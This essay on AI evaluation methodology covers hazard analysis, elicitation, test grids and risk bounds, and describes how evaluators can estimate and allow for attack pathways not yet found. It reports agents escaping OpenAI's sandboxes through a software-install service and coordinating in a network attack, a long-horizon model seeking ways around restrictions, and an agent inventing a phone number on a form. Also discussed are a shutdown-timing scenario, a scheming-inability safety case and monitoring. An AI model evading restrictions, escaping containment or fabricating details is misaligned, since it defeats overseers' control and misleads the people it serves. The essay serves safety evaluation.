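A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the drawings of a process. A team that knows the plant goes through the drawings section by section and states what each section is meant to do. To identify possible deviations, the team combines quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure with a short list of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than". For each deviation that makes sense, they record possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decide what to change.

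At T2, applying the guide word "no" to cooling water would have quickly led a team to the single water supply with no backup. It wouldn't necessarily have led them to the reaction between sodium and the solvent, because somebody had to know, or think to ask, what the mixture does above 390°F. The 2008 hazard study at the Givaudan plant missed the decomposing sugar in the same way.

Teams also tend to consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss accidents that happen only when two occur together. Because they look for departures from the intended design, they may not notice that the design itself is unsafe.

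The same guide words work on a plan for an AI evaluation. Suppose the plan says that each agent will work alone on a simulated network for at most 10 million tokens while staff monitor it:

| Guide word | Deviation to consider |
|---|---|
| More | An agent keeps working for days |
| As well as | Agents exchange messages while they work |
| Other than | An agent attacks a machine outside the test |
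| No | Nobody reads the alarms overnight |

This table is easy to write after the Hugging Face attack, so it is little evidence of whether a team would have thought of the second row beforehand. But finding that row took only four guide words, and a team that had written it down would at least have had to explain why the agents couldn't communicate.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a way to look for such accidents by studying who or what controls each part of a system. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an imagined AI company that uses an agent for internal research and fears that the agent will leak confidential code.

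The method has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions.
2. They draw a diagram of the controllers, which can be people, teams or programs, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might not be given when needed, be given when it does harm, come at the wrong time, or last for the wrong duration.
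4. They work out why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not be carried out.

One command in Mylius's analysis is the security team's order to shut the agent down. Mylius finds in the third stage that the order could come too late, and suggests reasons in the fourth. For instance, the research leaders might want to finish an urgent project, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. No test of the model would reveal this problem. In another scenario, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug that nobody notices.

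The analysis can take modest effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and according to Google's report, doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made that judgement in hindsight about ordinary software, so it is only weak evidence that the analysis would help AI developers.

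Mylius's study shows that a structured search can add to an unstructured one, but it doesn't show that STPA is better than older methods. Using STPA, he identified causes that an existing safety case for the same scenario had not made explicit. However, that safety case was a sketch, and its writers hadn't meant it to be exhaustive. Nobody analyzed the scenario with a HAZOP or a fault tree for comparison, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. He also worked from a published scenario, without access to a real company's systems.

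Mylius proposes a better test. A developer would assign one or two people to a single threat model, give them a few weeks to learn the method, and compare their findings with the hazards it had already found with its current process. The developer would also record the hours spent and how serious the new findings were.

STPA has limits too. Mylius took his hazards from an existing threat model, and a loss omitted at the first stage is unlikely to be found later. The analysis gives no probabilities, so it can't identify the dominant pathway. It also generates many questions. Mylius numbered at least 24 commands, and asking four questions about each gives nearly a hundred before the search for causes begins.

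### Testing one setup thoroughly

Hazard analysis can add a pathway to the list, but evaluators still have to test whether a model can use it. AISI spent two months standardizing how its teams do this. Under its protocol, researchers choose a baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis to do, and run a small pilot. They then look for and fix glaring failures, such as an agent using a tool incorrectly, and try prompting techniques that could plausibly raise the score. They use separate tasks for tuning and for the final test, and they report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

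AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. That is a good reason to take elicitation seriously, but AISI doesn't say how much its checklist improves its researchers' results. The protocol mainly requires skilled labor. It makes a chosen test less likely to be weak, but evaluators can't use it to find out that they chose the wrong task.

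It is simpler to plot performance against token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues did, because one set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. The large gains on cyber tasks show that this is worth doing. Evaluators still have to do the longest runs, and the curve describes only the scaffold used in them.

Ablations can show which parts of a setup matter. For a setup with five optional components, removing them one at a time requires testing six configurations, including the full one. Testing every combination requires 32, but it can reveal components that substitute for each other or only work together. A single well-chosen rerun can also be informative, as the experiment that paired a weak model with Claude 3 Opus shows. Ablations can't test components that the setup never had, so evaluators also need to try adding components.

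### Giving the job to other people

A single team tends to use the same tools and make the same assumptions each time. Palisade, a research group, tried to avoid this by running AI contests. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in which outsiders entered AI agents against human teams.

The first competition had 20 challenges, 48 hours and a $7,500 prize fund. Palisade chose the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of those four was a second Palisade entry, an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests, so trying a second tool in-house would have exposed most of the underestimate.

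The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges, and the gap between AI entries was much larger:

| AI entry | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| CAI (an outside team) | 20 |
| Palisade, with Claude Code | 5 |
| Palisade, with Aider | 3 |
| Palisade, with its own agent | 2 |

Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. This can't be the whole explanation, because the software could have attempted the other 20 or so challenges, and Palisade's best entry solved five in total. The teams could also differ in model and effort as well as tools, so the comparison isn't an ablation.

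Contests cost more than their prize money suggests. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, so even the whole prize fund would have paid them only $15 an hour. But in the first competition, another entrant matched CAI's result of 19 after 17 hours of work, so that much labor wasn't always necessary.

The larger weakness of a public contest is that it tests only the teams that choose to enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though another start-up, the one behind CAI, asked to join. Companies with strong private tools may have little reason to show them, and criminals have even less. A public contest would also be a bad way to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. For that, a developer could give several vetted teams the same model and tell them not to share tools or results until they had finished.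 This would cost more, and the teams might still have learned the same methods from the same papers.

### Letting models look for problems

Evaluators can also automate the search. In automated capability discovery, one model invents tasks and ways of scoring them, and a second model attempts the tasks. The first model then uses the results, especially surprising ones, to choose new tasks. This method can produce far more tasks than a human team could write.

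In December 2026 OpenAI described a related approach, in which AI agents act as auditors and try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI says the auditors look for weaknesses that ordinary use and fixed tests don't reveal. But their findings depend on their methods, access and computing resources, and don't show how often a problem would occur in practice. OpenAI therefore combines the audits with fixed tests, which allow comparisons between models, and with monitoring of real use.

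Running a model costs much less than hiring experts, but people still have to check what it finds. METR had trouble with errors in Sol's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts, which suggests that checking could take a lot of work. The searching model may also miss the same pathways as the tested model, especially if both come from the same developer, and it is likely to favor tasks that it can score.

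### Open-world evaluations

Even a wide range of artificial tasks can leave out ordinary real-world obstacles, such as forms, passwords and waiting for a reply. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for giving agents a few long, realistic tasks and closely studying what they do. People may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the capability under test, as long as evaluators record every intervention.

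In their first trial, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. After two dry runs, the agent built the app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details.

The total cost was about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Setting up the environment had taken eight hours of work and another $50. Similar evaluations have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

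The trial revealed a pathway that coding benchmarks leave out. If an agent can handle the paperwork as well as the programming, someone could flood the App Store with automated submissions. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about this four weeks before they published their findings. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed.

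One success shows that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. The method is also bad for comparing models, because the environment changes and two runs of the same model can differ more than two models do. Reading the logs takes time and expertise, and a long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens.

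For dangerous capabilities, the method has a more basic limit. Evaluators can publish a harmless app, but they can't ask an agent to attack a real hospital. They have to simulate the most harmful part of the task or leave it out, which makes the test less realistic.

### A grid with 243 cells

Suppose evaluators want to vary five features of a cyber test, each with three levels:

| Feature | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
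|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novice | Skilled criminal | State team |
| Tools | Chat only | Command line and web | Specialist hacking tools |
| Token budget per agent | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Model access | Public version | Safeguards removed | Retrained for hacking |
| Number of agents | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

There are 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations. If the evaluators ran each one ten times, they would need 2,430 runs for every task.

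They can save most of this work by asking for less. Instead of testing every combination, they can make sure that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. Five features form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 to cover. One test covers ten of them at once. At least nine tests are necessary, because any two features already have nine combinations. Nine turn out to be enough for four features but not for five. These eleven work:

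| Test | Actor | Tools | Budget | Access | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first test sets everything to its strongest level. Tests 2 to 6 repeat the pattern 3-1-1-1-2, moving it one place to the right each time, and tests 7 to 11 do the same with 3-2-2-2-1. A reader can check any pair by looking for all nine combinations in its two columns. Ten runs of each test make 110 runs, less than a twentieth of the full number.

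Software testers use designs like this because many bugs appear whenever two particular settings meet. A dangerous capability might need more than two, and coverage then falls quickly:

| Levels that must occur together | Combinations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| 3 | 110 of 270 | 41% |
| 4 | 55 of 405 | 14% |
| 5 | 11 of 243 | 4.5% |

The gaps include some realistic cases. A state team uses the public model only in test 2, with no tools and the smallest budget. None of the eleven tests covers the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the operators used the public model as a coding agent with ordinary security tools. The tests also omit the combination of removed safeguards, a large budget and a thousand agents, which roughly describes OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face attack.

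Test 1 partly makes up for this. If strengthening a feature never makes an attack less likely to succeed, an attack that reliably fails with every feature at its strongest level would also fail in the other 242 combinations. That assumption is risky, because some scaffolds help one model and hurt another, and a thousand agents might interfere with each other. A success in test 1 also doesn't show whether a novice could do the same.

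Testing a combination doesn't guarantee detecting what it can do. If an attack succeeds in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and ten independent runs still have an 11% chance.

Evaluators should adjust the design by adding tests for combinations that their threat model treats as likely and replacing any that could not occur. They should be careful about calling a combination impossible. For example, a novice is unlikely to retrain a model for hacking, but might download one that somebody else has retrained.

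### Adding cells after an incident

The grid varies only the features its designers thought of. For example, the table has no column for communication between agents, which was part of the Hugging Face attack, so a thousand isolated agents and a thousand agents with a message board would fall in the same cell.

After an incident, evaluators can first try to describe it with the existing columns. If the incident fits a cell, they should test that cell and its neighbors, which each differ from it in one feature. With five features at three levels, each cell has ten neighbors, so this adds at most eleven tests. The neighbors serve as small ablations. For example, if the attack still succeeds with one agent but fails with a smaller budget, the budget matters more than the number of agents, at least near that cell.

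If the incident doesn't fit, the grid needs a new level or a new column. For example, a column for communication between agents might have the levels none, accidental and intended. Adding it triples the grid to 729 cells, but a good design can still cover every pair with 12 tests, one more than before. Evaluators can therefore add a column even when they aren't sure that it matters.

OpenAI let staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up, and that existing evaluations had not captured this. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs as well as single actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards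 caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

Replays of past incidents test whether a fix works on the failures that prompted it. They are weaker evidence about new failures, so evaluators should set some incidents aside while designing the safeguards and use them only to check the safeguards afterwards.

Near misses deserve the same treatment, and they can give earlier warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they later did at Three Mile Island. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the same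 mistake at higher power could be serious, but the warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when their valve stuck open 18 months after the one at Davis-Besse.

The earlier incident at Davis-Besse involved a stuck valve and the same operator mistake as Three Mile Island. Only the power level was different, so the two events are neighboring cells in the grid. Evaluators who record a near miss can look for its neighbors by asking which single change would have made the outcome much worse, and then test that change first.

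## How can one estimate and allow for pathways not yet found?

Evaluators cannot prove that they have found every pathway, so they also need to estimate what they missed. Four fairly simple calculations can help. Each depends on an assumption about how the testers chose what to try, and attackers will choose differently, so developers and regulators also need ways to act sensibly when the estimates are wrong.

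### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose a model attempts an attack 300 times and fails every time. If it has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Getting the bound down to 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 failures.

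A bound of 1% isn't very reassuring if attackers can keep trying. Someone with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The attempts may not be independent either. Evaluators might reach 300 attempts by running 30 tasks ten times each. If the model either always solves a task or never does, the repeats add no information, and the bound from 30 tasks is about 9.5%.

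The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Evaluators who ran AISI's 32-step network attack 300 times with a 10-million-token limit would have seen 300 failures, and could have correctly concluded that the success rate at that limit was probably below 1%. With a higher limit, one model completed the attack in most of its attempts.

### Six pathways that appeared once

When some attacks succeed, the rare ones give a clue to those nobody has seen. Suppose evaluators sort 200 successful attempts by pathway and find six pathways that appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success uses a new pathway is the number of pathways seen once, f₁, divided by the number of successes, n:

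U = f₁ / n = 6 / 200 = 3%

We can see why by treating each of the 200 successes in turn as if it had come last. Its pathway would have been new in six cases and already seen in the other 194.

With only six such pathways, the estimate is rough, and anything from about 1% to 6% is plausible. It also doesn't show how many pathways are missing, since the 3% could come from one pathway or from dozens. And it holds only if the next attempt comes from the same process, with the same model, tools and testers.

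Software testers have tried this method on real programs. They often use a fuzzer, which feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to see whether any exposes a flaw. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code, is its species. Ecologists had by then spent three decades developing ways to estimate the species they hadn't caught.

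The comparison helps show what a researcher has learned after running a fuzzer for a week and finding no vulnerability. An input that exposed a vulnerability would count as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. A client could ask for a bound of one in 100 million, and the researcher could estimate how much more testing that would take.

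Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as inputs accumulated, even though the standard formulas assume random sampling and AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that triggered interesting behavior.

The method would probably work less well for AI evaluations. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote, whereas AI evaluators may have a few hundred successes. People also have to judge whether two attacks used the same pathway, while a computer can record which path a fuzzing input took. More fundamentally, the bound covers only what the same fuzzer would find next, so it excludes flaws that the fuzzer can't reach, even if a person reading the code might notice them quickly.

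### Two teams and 25 pathways

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of a fish population. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Evaluators can apply the same method to pathways, using two teams in place of two catches.

Suppose one team finds 20 pathways and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's pathways. If it was just as good at finding the ones the first team missed, its 15 are about half of all the pathways there are:

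N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different pathways, so about 5 remain.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose another 30 pathways require knowledge of industrial control systems that neither team has. Both counts and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 60, with 35 unfound. A milder version of this problem is almost unavoidable, because both teams will find the more obvious pathways. If the teams deliberately look in different places, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

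The estimate also depends heavily on which pathways are judged to be the same. If a reviewer decides that two of the ten pathways counted as shared are really different, the estimated total rises to 37.5 and the number not yet found rises from 5 to 10.5. If the two teams have similar training, it is probably best to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

The fourth calculation allows for mistakes in the analysis. Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full risk is:

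P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were, the second term is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the reported risk, so the reported risk has almost no effect on the total. Ord and colleagues use 0.1% for both numbers in their example and get a total risk of just over one in a million.

The chance of a flaw in the report is probably higher than 0.1%. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They also describe a US particle collider's safety analysis, which put the risk of destroying the Earth through one exotic process below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000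 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

That analysis did contain a flaw. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. But when they corrected for this, their bound on the risk was even lower. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

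Nobody has a good way to estimate that figure, as Ord and colleagues admit. Raising it from 1% to 10% in the example raises the answer to one in 10,000. The formula is much better at showing that a tiny estimate isn't credible than at supplying a better one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With an estimate that small, practically all the risk comes from the chance that the physics is wrong.

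Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw might just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Their example of a failed model, Castle Bravo's lithium, has not held up, though the formula doesn't depend on it.

AI evaluators rarely claim risks as low as one in a billion, so the correction is usually smaller. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of a release is 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total risk is then about 0.6%, about six times the developer's figure.

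A second argument helps a lot if it can fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two capability tests that use the same scaffold are not independent, but a capability test and a monitoring system are closer to being so.

### Attackers don't choose at random

The first three calculations treat attempts as random draws, but an attacker's choices are not random. Suppose one tool configuration in 200 makes an attack succeed half the time, and no other configuration works. Testers who pick a configuration at random for each of 300 trials have a 47% chance of seeing no successes. Their 1% upper bound on the average success rate would be correct, since that rate is 0.25%. But an attacker who knows the right configuration succeeds half the time.

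Attackers also respond to defences. The 3% in the Good–Turing example is the proportion of successes that use new pathways while the old ones still work. If the developer blocks every known pathway, all later successes will use new ones.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by paying testers for success and letting them choose their methods and share what works. Testers will then choose more as attackers would, although they still won't know everything attackers know.

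Another problem is that harms differ in size, so a small share of attacks can account for most of the expected cost. Suppose successful attacks cost $1 million on average along known pathways and $1 billion along new ones. If 3% of successful attacks use new pathways, they account for about 97% of the expected cost. Evaluators could estimate severe and mild pathways separately, but they will usually have the least data on the severe ones.

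### Incomplete models in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators have to make decisions with risk analyses that they know are incomplete. In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates parameter uncertainty (an analyst may have the wrong value for a number), model uncertainty (the analyst may describe a process wrongly), and completeness uncertainty (the analyst may leave something out). As examples of what can be left out, a 2007 draft gave phenomena that nobody has recognized and known factors that have no agreed method of analysis. These correspond closely to unlisted and untested pathways in an AI evaluation.

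The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (probabilistic risk assessments) in 2009 and last revised it in March 2017. The guidance lists a program of monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the possible responses to completeness uncertainty. Operators can run such a program without estimating the probability of something they have not thought of.

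Monitoring works best when problems start small and someone passes on the warning. After the near miss at Davis-Besse, the warning wasn't passed on. Monitoring works badly for harms that arrive all at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this point about AI, where some harms could be irreversible and leave no opportunity to learn from them.

### A lower bound where decisions need an upper one

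OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly allows for pathways not yet found. It calls any one-time attempt at elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. To approximate the attacker in its threat model, OpenAI aims to test with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. It may also fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights. OpenAI says it will reassess its tests as elicitation improves.

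AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that evaluations give a lower bound, when the whole point is to get an upper bound. This seems right, because a developer that wants to release a model needs to know how dangerous it could be at most. OpenAI says it allows for the uncertainty, but it doesn't give the size of the allowance in its section on evaluation.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out the critical level of cyber capability. It had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. Under this rule, doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards, so the company doesn't have to know exactly how capable the model is. How well the rule works depends on what evidence OpenAI would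 accept as ruling the capability out. If no evidence would be enough, every model would trigger the safeguards, and if the model only had to fail a few tests, the rule would offer little protection.

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, and this second version dates from April 2025. The company said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it.

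The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also addresses weak elicitation. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though the European Commission says that its safety chapter matters only to a small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which should match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. The listed methods include fine-tuning the model and changing its computing budget, tools and scaffold.

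This should make weakly tested pathways less common, and it calls for the comparison with attackers needed to support a limited claim of inability. But a company could follow it perfectly for every pathway on its list and still miss a pathway it hasn't listed.

### Safety cases that argue from inability

A safety case uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. For AI, the argument may be that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), or that the model is unlikely to try to cause it (alignment).

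Google DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacked enough of at least one. Better elicitation could reveal a mistake in the second claim but not in the first, which an omitted pathway would make false. If a model can cause severe harm without stealth, the argument fails even if the stealth tests were perfect.

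The six outside reviewers looked for such pathways in ordinary accidents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a bad software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both accidents began with a single change that people had accepted under ordinary oversight, and neither involved hidden behaviour.

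The examples aren't equally strong. The reviewers defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount of money. CrowdStrike's update qualifies, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. But DeepMind seems to have meant something worse, since it has elsewhere described severe harm as significantly harming humanity. Even so, the reviewers gave a concrete reason to doubt the first claim, and the whole review took only about four months of one person's work.

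An inability argument is less fragile when the safety case doesn't depend on it alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a similar argument and finds that many objections that would defeat a case based on inability alone matter less when the case relies mainly on control and other safeguards. The formula for flawed arguments predicts this, as long as the safeguards don't depend on the same tests.

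Developers are still learning to write safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

### Margins, staged access and retesting

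The simplest way to allow for the unknown is a fixed margin. If a model would be dangerous when it can solve 50% of some set of tasks, the developer could act when it solves 30%. This covers an elicitation gap of up to 20 points. A margin is easy to check and hard to dispute later, but the right size varies widely, because better setups added anything from almost nothing to nearly the whole score on the tests described earlier. A margin also cannot be applied to an unlisted pathway, which has no score.

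Nobody can judge whether a company's margin is big enough until the company also says how much risk it would accept. In the assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks, all scored below 25% on defining an acceptable level of risk, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Staged access limits the damage from a pathway that is discovered after release. A developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and then expands access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees, and outside release), with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

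The early stages can give false reassurance. If 1,000 users cause no serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.3% per user, which would still allow 3,000 incidents among a million users. The developer has also often vetted the first users, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how everyone else will behave. Staging also can't help much once the weights are public.

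Retesting rules deal with evidence that goes out of date. OpenAI says it will reassess a model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the change makes the old report inapplicable. It will also retest when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain. These triggers are sensible, but a new scaffold built by someone else is harder to cover, because the model hasn't changed and the developer may not hear about it. OpenAI says it watches for better elicitation methods and retests "as needed", which leaves the timing open.

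DeepMind's approach relied more on the timing of its tests. If a model stayed below an early warning level, the company assumed that models developed before the next regular test would stay below the danger threshold. The reviewers objected that the company was trying to improve many of the underlying abilities, and they wanted the safety case to state which observations would invalidate it.

In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that companies can't easily compare their perplexity values. A threshold based on perplexity alone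 would therefore miss many of the gains that cause elicitation gaps.

### Safeguards that don't need a list

Some safeguards can work against a pathway that nobody has thought of. For example, an agent with no internet connection can't attack outside computers over the internet, whatever method it would have used.

In the earlier example, ten tested pathways each carried a 0.5% risk and an untested one carried 20%, for a total risk of 23.9%. Eliminating all ten tested pathways would still leave 20%. A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts along every pathway, including the untested one, would reduce the total to about 2.5%.

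No real safeguard covers every pathway equally. A filter on a company's servers doesn't affect someone who has stolen the weights. OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to contain its agents whatever they tried, but the agents got out through a service for installing software. If the safeguard in the example missed the untested pathway completely, the risk would still be above 20%.

OpenAI now uses several layers of safeguards, so that the others can help if one fails. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This test covers the pathway the company overlooked before the Hugging Face attack. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

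Layers of protection can share a weakness, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did because their cables ran side by side. The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe one way this could happen with AI. A current model could weaken the company's safety systems, or employees could come to rely on it too much, and a later model could take advantage.

These safeguards are the best option against unlisted pathways because they can work without anyone predicting the route. If evaluators have tested a pathway only weakly, a margin and a better test may take much less work than these safeguards. Retesting takes little work when nothing has changed, so there is not much reason to skip it.

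### Would allowing for unknowns block every decision?

If evaluators can always imagine another missing pathway, they could use that possibility to oppose any release. Ord and colleagues consider an extreme version of this objection, in which their argument might seem to forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world.

They answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause the disaster, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works well for pencils but less well for a model that is good at hacking, because there are plausible ways for the model to cause harm, and the risks of holding it back don't obviously cancel them out.

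*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry under its usual name, Pascal's mugging, where someone uses a tiny probability of an enormous loss to justify almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is fair for AI as a whole, but any single release could pose much less risk than the technology does over several decades.

The allowance for pathways not yet found doesn't have to be unlimited. Ord and colleagues accept a remaining risk if it is small enough for what is at stake, and independent arguments can reduce it. The NRC's guidance also assumes that regulators will make decisions with incomplete analyses.

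Holding a model back can also cause unknown harms. Defenders might have used it to find and repair flaws, or a less careful company might release something similar first. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. This avoids a standstill, but a company under commercial pressure has a reason to find that the conditions are met.

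A developer could publish its allowance for untested pathways before running the tests. For example, it might add two percentage points to its risk estimate, and promise to cut this to one if two separate teams find mostly the same pathways and an outside review finds no serious gap. Both numbers would be guesses, but critics could dispute them, and the developer couldn't quietly change them after seeing the results.
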